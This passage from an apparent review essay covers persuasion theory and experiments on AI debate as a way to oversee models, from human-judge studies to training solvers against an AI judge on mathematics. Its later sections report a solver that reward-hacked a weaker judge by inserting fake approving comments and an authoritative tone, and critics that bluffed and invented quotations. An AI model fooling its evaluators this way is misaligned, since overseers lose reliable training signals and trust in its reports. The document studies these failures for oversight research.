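Kamenica and Gentzkow relax the assumption in some respects. The prosecutor may withhold results, as long as the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. He also has no reason to investigate further after seeing the result, because a cleared defendant is certainly innocent and more evidence about a flagged one could only put a conviction at risk. If a persuader cannot commit at all, the model still gives an upper limit, which for this prosecutor is 60 convictions however he communicates.

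Some institutions come close to the assumption. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking may find it hard to suppress the results, but they can limit how precise the studies are. Such constraints secure honest reporting of existing evidence but leave the persuader free to decide what evidence to create. That freedom has limits. If an unexpected witness comes forward with testimony that helps the accused, *Brady* obliges the prosecutor to disclose it, even when it undermines the case he planned.

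### What an opponent can add

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when parties supply verifiable information, adding an opponent to answer the persuader is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough. Much of the case for adversarial courts and a free press depends on the conventional wisdom that an opponent is the obvious remedy.

Suppose a car seller has inspection results for ten parts and can withhold a result but not forge one. If the buyer knows there are ten results and assumes any missing one is bad, the seller has a reason to show every good one, and the buyer learns everything without a second seller. But if she doesn't know that the inspection covered the brakes, she will infer nothing from the seller's silence about them. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model has the same weakness, because it treats evidence as if nobody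 had selected it.

A second salesman from the same dealership wouldn't mention the brakes either. But a competitor who had the inspection results and wanted the sale to fail would show them to the buyer, who could then learn about the brakes without being suspicious or knowing anything about cars. More generally, a judge needs neither suspicion nor expertise if, whatever the truth is, someone who can prove it wants it known.

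The prosecutor's case differs because he decides what evidence will exist. Suppose he keeps his test, and a defence lawyer uses the same method against him by adding a test that proves guilt for one guilty defendant in 30 and otherwise shows nothing. The absence of proof is now slight evidence of innocence, so the probability of guilt for the other 59 flagged defendants falls from 50% to 49%, and the judge acquits them all. She convicts one person instead of 60, but her verdicts are right only 71 times out of 100, up from 70.

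The prosecutor would not accept fewer than 30 convictions, because he could get 30 by having every case settled beyond doubt. The defence can also order a complete investigation, so it need never accept more than 30. Since each side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium must produce exactly 30 convictions on average. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium of a contest like this one, where there are two possible states of the world and the opposed parties care about the result. As long as some doubt remains, at least one side can profit from another test.

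The proof assumes that both sides can choose from a wide range of tests. A version of the result still holds if each side can only repeat one basic trial as often as it likes, roughly as a company does when it chooses the sample size for a study. The result fails when the set of tests is very limited, and adding an opponent can then even reduce what the judge learns.

People in experiments have not reached full disclosure either. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) reports that two senders revealed more in total than one and left the receiver better off, but did not reveal everything.

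### Rivals who both stay silent

Many competitors have interests that conflict only in part. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can disclose nothing or let every patient find out whether its own drug would work for them. The table shows the share of all patients who buy a company's drug.

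| | Rival discloses nothing | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company discloses nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company discloses | 20% | 34% |

Each company sells more by disclosing nothing, whatever its rival does. If only one company discloses, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Among the other 80%, those who always buy something choose the rival's drug, because it might still work for them. Both companies therefore disclose nothing, and each sells to 25% of patients. If they had coordinated, they would have disclosed everything and each sold to 34%, so competition leaves patients less informed than a cartel would.

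If each company could also publish findings about its rival's drug, each would reveal where the other's drug fails, and full disclosure would become an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise from this. They call an information environment *Blackwell-connected*, after the statistician David Blackwell, if each party can raise the total information to any higher level that all of them together could reach, whatever the others disclose. When this condition holds, the parties would never reveal strictly more by acting together than they do as competitors. If they did, at least one of them would prefer the fuller disclosure and could have brought it about alone. When the condition fails, there are always some preferences under which competition makes the audience less well informed.

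Even a party that wants the truth known may be unable to establish it alone. In another of their examples, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and a competitor does not, so doubts about safety hurt the first company and help the second. If either company could do enough research to settle the question alone, the first would do so. If each can do only a limited amount, the first does all it can, the second does none, and consumers remain in doubt.

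The guarantee is also limited because it compares competing persuaders with colluding ones, not with full disclosure. It assumes that evidence costs nothing to produce, that everyone discloses simultaneously, and that nobody can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, adding persuaders can leave the judge worse off, because each discloses less when others disclose more.

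The 2018 debate game only partly meets these conditions. Its sides are fully opposed, but they speak in turn and may be unable to find the flaws they want to reveal.

### Selection, order and framing

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor as choosing information with the "intent of manipulating" the judge's action. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, however, he does not manipulate her, because nothing about his influence is hidden. She knows who is addressing her, what he wants and how he designed the test. She reasons for herself and lacks only the better evidence he chose not to gather, which she knows is missing.

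Outside the model, listeners seldom know how a speaker came by the evidence. Imagine a company testing a drug that has a 50% chance of working. A trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The company announces, truthfully, that a trial has found the drug effective. If it ran only one trial, the probability that the drug works is 94%. If it ran 20 and kept quiet about the rest, the probability is only 61%, because at least one positive result was almost certain if the drug works and 64% likely if it doesn't. A fact-checker would pass the announcement in both cases, but a reader who assumes a single trial when there were 20 is about 33 percentage points too confident. The missing transparency also damages her autonomy, because she can't correct for a selection she doesn't know about. A public register of trials would show her how many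 the company ran.

Framing can have a similar effect even when the listener has all the figures. The prosecutor could truthfully say that his test has never missed a guilty defendant. The defence could truthfully say that half the people it flags are innocent. A perfect reasoner who knew the test's error rates and the 30% starting point would draw the same conclusion from either description. A less careful judge might convict on the first and hesitate on the second. The danger grows when guilt is rarer. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, the same test would still catch all of them, but about four in five of the people it flagged would be innocent.

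The order in which parties speak can change which evidence they are willing to produce, even though the order of a fixed set of evidence makes no difference to a perfect reasoner. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a party may withhold a fact it would like the audience to have because it fears rivals will respond with further facts it would rather keep out. Li and Norman, in *Sequential persuasion*, find that speaking in turn never produces a more informative equilibrium than speaking simultaneously, and is always less informative when there are only two possible states. Li and Norman's *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (2018) gives examples in which adding a speaker leaves the audience less informed because the speakers take turns.

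Hearing a speaker admit weaknesses does little to protect a judge. *Strategic Argumentation* cites an advertisement for the database program dBase IV which disclosed that the program cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. The admissions were part of an attempt to persuade customers that dBase IV was the better product. A grader who rewards balance by counting concessions could therefore reward a speaker for choosing the concessions that least weaken their case.

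*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a September preprint from the Australian research agency CSIRO, finds that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debater conveys. For example, someone who correctly concludes that a medicine works may have heard only about its benefits and still have a poor idea of whether to take it.

All these defences are weaker when the listener cannot tell who is speaking. A missing inspection result makes the buyer suspicious only if the buyer knows that the seller has the results and wants the sale. Kwiek (2025), in *Babel*, studies audiences that cannot tell who sent which message, as happens in election campaigns, and finds that some senders may then gain from sabotaging the shared message.

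## Debate compared with one-sided advice: tests on human and AI judges

In most experiments on debate, the judge knows that each debater is arguing for an assigned answer and that one of the two answers is wrong. The questions usually come from QuALITY, the reading benchmark that Guan and Hou also used, and concern lengthy short stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Software checks each quotation against the text and marks those that match. A debater can therefore select evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does, but cannot pass off a forged quotation as genuine.

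*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a woman who looks forward to founding a community and having many children. The other says the family hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather, who complains that his relatives are waiting to inherit his hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but neither includes the family's reason for setting out.

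In consultancy, the model argues for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. If *t* is again the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers, the judge's accuracy is ½ + (*t* − *f*)/2. The same equation holds for debate if *t* is the right side's win rate and *f* the wrong side's. In both set-ups, a system rewarded for winning again gains *t* − *f* from being right.

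### Results up to 2024

In the first tests, reported in two 2022 papers, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let human debaters argue at greater length and interact with the judge. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy (one-sided advice).

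Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges, compared with judges who received no help. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, although Arnesen and colleagues consider this trend ambiguous for the strongest models. They also point out that Khan's model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees that often accepts at least 80% of wrong answers and cannot score above 60%, so some of debate's lead over consultancy may have come from the judge's unusually high rate of agreement with consultants.

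Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Part of debate's success on the stories probably came from giving the judge pieces of a text it could not otherwise read.

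### What an opponent does to persuasive skill

Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win, which the earlier experiments with human judges had not done. Their debater was a Llama model with eight billion parameters that argued against copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side at the end. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct. They trained a consultant in the same way, but without an opponent. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts, because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

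Training made both models more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant convinced the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points with the better debaters (p < 0.000001) but did not rise with the better consultants.

The judge's accuracy after consultancy averaged 68%, so by the formula t − f, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, was about 0.36. If that gap stayed constant during training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 68% for correct answers and from 18% to 32% for wrong ones, so the consultant became 14 points more convincing whether or not it was right.

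In a debate, general persuasiveness largely cancels out because both sides can use it. Suppose repeating a claim makes it more convincing, whether or not it is true. A consultant, who argues unopposed, can use repetition to win more often with both right and wrong answers. Debaters also have a reason to use it, but once both do, it no longer decides who wins. The result then depends on skills that work better for one side, and accuracy rises if that side is usually the right one. Finding the passage that settles a question is one such skill.

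The models' behaviour fits this account. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, a barely significant drop, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested debaters and consultants with GPT-4o, a judge they had not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

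The two sides' tricks cancel out only when the debaters are equally skilled. Arnesen and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, so both sides had the same tricks available. Liu and colleagues found, with human judges, that having an opponent is not enough to neutralise tricks that only one side uses.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested two versions of consultancy that used a consultant for each answer. Accuracy was 72% when the judge rated the consultants separately and the researchers averaged the ratings, 75% when the judge read both consultants together, and 77% in a full debate. Hearing a case for each answer therefore accounted for seven of the nine points between one-sided consultancy and debate. Letting the speakers reply to each other added at most two points, and even those may reflect the debaters' different training. Single-turn debates, in which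 nobody could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts, although Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to account for much of debate's benefit.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if no evidence is hidden from the judge. In their setup, a *proposer* writes a solution and argues for it, and a *critic* says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is the same procedure without the critic.

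The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the claims for themselves.

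| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checks claims in consultancy | Judge checks claims in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
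| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are not. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better after consultancy, so the first gain shrank to 7.3 points.

In the first three pairs, which gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For instance, a critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the last two pairs, which didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony.

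Where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This raises t − f by 0.07 to 0.10. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect on the programming problems, because it added advocacy without a check on it.

This is still a hypothesis because the experiment tested only five pairs. In each pair, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers measure both conditions before relying on debate.

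They also found that the critic's first statement produced the whole benefit. In the pairs that gained, removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Together with Arnesen's single-turn result, this suggests that current debates help mainly by giving the judge a second opinion. The benefit in either experiment did not depend on the long exchange that gives the theoretical game its power.

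### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually already have a view on a contested claim. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims with a known answer, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate, or one randomly chosen side in a consultancy. In both formats it cited reference sources and the judges could ask questions. Each format had 448 sessions.

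| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points (p < 0.01), compared with 4.7 for sceptics (p = 0.2). The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. This difference between the groups could be chance, since a direct test of it gave p = 0.13.

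Judges ended up agreeing with a correct consultant about 84% of the time and with a wrong one about 63% of the time. When a wrong consultant contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge abandoned it in half the sessions. In debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, so being right raised a debater's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, compared with 21 for a consultant. A system trained on these judges' verdicts would therefore initially gain about twice as much from being accurate if it had an opponent.

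Judges' stated confidence also matched outcomes less well after consultancy than after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always being 50% confident would have earned 0.25, a better score than the judges got after consultancy.

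According to two language models' classifications, the arguments in both formats relied mostly on conflicting evidence and seldom on stories or appeals to emotion. This is encouraging for the judges' autonomy, but GPT-4o had received no reward for winning these debates, so the finding doesn't show which tactics such training would favour.

### The October 2026 experiment

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and black hole imaging. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the assigned statements in three short turns per side,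 and each human judge answered before and after reading the arguments.

The study kept 507 participants across five experiments, but only 172 of them were in the main comparison. Accuracy among the 92 who read a debate on the question they were judging rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0).

These p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed their answer. After debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. A split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The published p-value is higher because Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. After consultancy, 16 people switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

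A significant gain in one group and none in another does not establish that the groups differ. A rough comparison of the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing the groups' changes in score gives about 0.03 before any correction, but the debate group started well below chance and had more room to improve. The studies together provide stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy. Debate led by ten points in Michael's and Rahman's experiments and by nine in Arnesen's and Carro's, despite very different questions and judges.

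Most of the improvement came from people who had started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among people who had started with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people a different question on the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which was not significantly better than guessing.

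Ten topics is a small sample, and in all of them the true position is that a technology or discovery is real, or that scientists are making progress towards it, while the false position denies this. A debater can show that supersonic passenger aircraft existed by naming Concorde, but no single fact would prove that they didn't. This is the favourable kind of question in Kovařík and Carey's terms, because the honest side can settle it with one short argument. The results might have been worse if some topics had been celebrated breakthroughs that never happened. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that no domain experts checked the statements.

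### Language models in the judge's seat

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table shows judges with no instructed beliefs.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
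| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, answered most questions correctly at first, but its accuracy then fell to about the level of guessing. Debate was not the only format that lowered accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4 also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little and still mislead them. Khan's model judges had not seen the story and started near chance, so they had much more to learn.

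Carro and colleagues told the judge models to hold either a true or a false general belief, to give them something to unlearn. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4 instead moved further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% under the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% under the false one. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt asked judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons. A judge that kept its assigned belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

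Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result with GPT-4o as judge, which was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as people were. Giving it personas based on the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs raised its accuracy to 78.5% if the debaters knew those details and 77.3% if they didn't. But the personas did not make it a better stand-in for people, since after debate it agreed with the human verdicts 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one.

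### Testing juries

The jump from 45.8% to 65.3% for weighted human juries overstates the effect of voting because it includes the effect of the debate itself. Carro and colleagues later assembled 72 hypothetical juries of three from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each jury would have decided before and after it.

A better comparison is with single judges after debate, about 59% of whom were right in the three experiments that supplied the group members. If three such judges err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Simple majorities in the experiment were right 62.5% of the time, and giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Voting seems to have added roughly four points and weighting by confidence perhaps three more, although the second gain amounts to two groups out of 72.

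Judges' confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could use only these confident judgments as a training signal, but would have to discard almost three quarters of the total.

Discussion did not make people more accurate. Those who talked in small groups after the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on the panel. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The drop came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges had been told to hold the true general belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In panels of seven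 judges drawn from different models, individual accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion (p = 0.006), whereas panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so either difference could explain the improvement. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change accuracy under any of the schemes Carro and colleagues tried.

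### Debaters that never learn from the verdict

In the experiments by Rahman, Elasky and Carro, the debaters were existing models following instructions, and a verdict had no effect on how they argued the next case. The results therefore give *t* and *f* for one persuader at one level of skill. Both can change once a model is rewarded for winning, as *f* did in Wang's runs.

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer won 63% of the time in Rahman's sessions, without any practice on those judges. Training would reinforce whatever worked in the winning speeches, and it might likewise teach a debater which errors a particular judge overlooks. Carro and colleagues similarly note that their debates tested judges on typical arguments rather than on the most misleading ones a model could find. Tests that assign positions also miss the danger that a model free to choose its side would pick the one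 the judge already prefers.

Arnesen's experiment is the exception, and its four-point gain is the best evidence here that training debaters to win can help a judge. But the training was modest, with two rounds on 1,252 questions, and the quotation checks blocked an obvious way to cheat. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they could read the story. Arnesen and colleagues warn that this may be a poor model of a system that reasons better than its judge, and that stronger debaters might still confuse a judge with obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues note that when other researchers trained debaters on mathematics problems, accuracy rose but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

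## Training models against an AI judge on mathematics problems

Mathematics is useful for studying what a model learns when it practises on its judge thousands of times, because the correct answers are known. Researchers can withhold the answers from the judge, reward the model only on the judge's verdict, and then use the answers to count how often the verdict was wrong. They can also train another copy of the model on the correct answers to see how much it could have learned from a reward that arguments cannot influence.

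### Three ways to train one model

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared three ways of training the same model on competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model being trained (the policy) was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged. The judge solved about 67% of the problems when it attempted them itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

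| Set-up | Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge's votes on the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Solver with critic | Judge's votes after reading the solution and an attack on it | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | A program that compares the final answer with the answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. One model played both roles under different prompts and learned from both. It could reason privately in either role before writing the text the judge saw.

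The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the set-up with a critic reaches the higher peak accuracy. They admit this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The 45% also depends on a single training run with the true answers.

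The difference after the peak matters more in practice. When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed close to that level. A developer with an answer key could stop training the lone solver at its peak and end up only two points below debate. Without an answer key, the developer would see only a rising reward, which looks like a reason to continue.

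Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.62, but it drops to 0.14 if the judge starts accepting 80% of the wrong answers. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the solver trained alone and held up for much longer with a critic.

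### What the solver learned on its own

The lone solver learned to insert comments into its solutions, written as if by the judge or an opponent, that approved of its working. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues found that these habits were associated with high rewards for wrong answers.

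Meanwhile, the judge checked less. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the solver's steps and accept the solver's assumptions.

One accepted solution was to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed any number of the others. If *k* of the older letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing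 over all the piles gives the correct answer, 704.

The solver's text included an imaginary opponent who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the argument easy to follow. The real judge went through the same steps and agreed. It wrote in its summary that the secretary typed letter 9 last, although the solution had it typed first, and still called the reasoning sound.

Such tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the problems. The model trained on true answers then did much better on the problems it had practised than on unseen ones. For the models trained on the judge's votes, the gap in rewards between familiar and unfamiliar problems was smaller. A tone that impresses the judge works on almost any problem, while knowing how to count piles of letters helps with only a few. Kenton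 and colleagues therefore warn that if a model can fool the judge on even a small number of problems, this might change its behaviour on all the others.

### What the critic changed

In the main experiment with a critic, the solver did not develop the same hacking habits, although late in training it still used shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

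Some of the critic's objections were good. In one debate, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, and its answer depended on a sum being about 3.62. The critic objected that the sum could not take this value under the problem's conditions. The judge checked the claim at length and correctly ruled against the solver. In another debate, the solution was right, but the critic bluffed by claiming that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge redid the algebra and rejected the objection.

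The critic's default instructions were to serve the truth and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because the reward favored objecting. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge will probably give all eight votes to the solver, and the critic earns nothing. If it instead complains that the problem never specified real or complex numbers, and this wins one vote, it earns 0.125. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructions that asked only for the strongest case against the solution, and the trained critic behaved the same way.

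Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that argues like this because users would see only the solver's first answer. The critic's purpose is to make the training signal more accurate, and they compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the solver's answers come out correct. But the solver and critic share one set of weights, so the model that answers users' questions has also had long practice raising doubtful objections. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work whether debate training reduces or increases deception and other undesirable behaviour outside the game.

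Another difficulty for an honest critic was that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. A solver can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so a critic who truthfully points out the fault may lead the judge to the wrong verdict. To avoid this, the judge has to work out the answer independently, so debate saves much less work than promised.

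Irving and colleagues had feared that self-play could lead to cycles. Kenton and colleagues looked for them by matching solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages, and found no clear cycle. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved until about 25%.

Several simpler alternatives failed. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one, the solver learned to hack the judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. In preliminary runs, using an existing model as a fixed critic did no better than training the solver alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

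### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The lone solver hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. Training with a critic and a rebuttal against the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy on unseen problems as training with only a critic against the standard judge. The rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, since its verdicts were already reliable without it.

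The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Facing the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The solver's rebuttal also used bold type, capitals and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides than after reading only the critic. Kenton and colleagues tentatively count this in favour of longer debates, but admit they had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

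They also saw that with the rebuttal, the weak judge's reliability started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate. They suggest that keeping accuracy high may depend more on how fast a judge's reliability declines than on where it starts. Even a judge that makes many mistakes gives right answers an advantage over wrong ones if its error rate is stable, but that advantage gradually disappears if the mistakes multiply.

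### Instructions to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to work out the correct answer privately and then present a convincing wrong one. At first it mostly obeyed, though not skilfully, and accuracy was very low. Some solutions drew conclusions that their working did not support, and in one the solver wrote, where the judge could see it, that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, the solver began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with ordinary instructions, whether or not it faced a critic.

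Kenton and colleagues think giving the right answer was the easier way to win, because hiding an error from a judge that checks the steps takes more skill than avoiding the error. This advantage did not prevent hacking later. Against the standard judge, the lone solver first learned to ignore the instruction and then became less accurate again, while the solver with a critic held up better.

In one run with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also instructed the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, the judge believed them, and the verdicts became less reliable. The solver still reached about the same peak accuracy as it had with an ordinary critic. The researchers describe instructions to mislead as a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct, and they have not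 tested this.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

All the successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If a critic defeats right and wrong solutions alike, both receive almost no reward, so training no longer favors the right ones.

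The critic also has the advantage of choosing its attack after reading the solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this, because it forces the solver to write a very convincing solution. But even with a 150-word limit, the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

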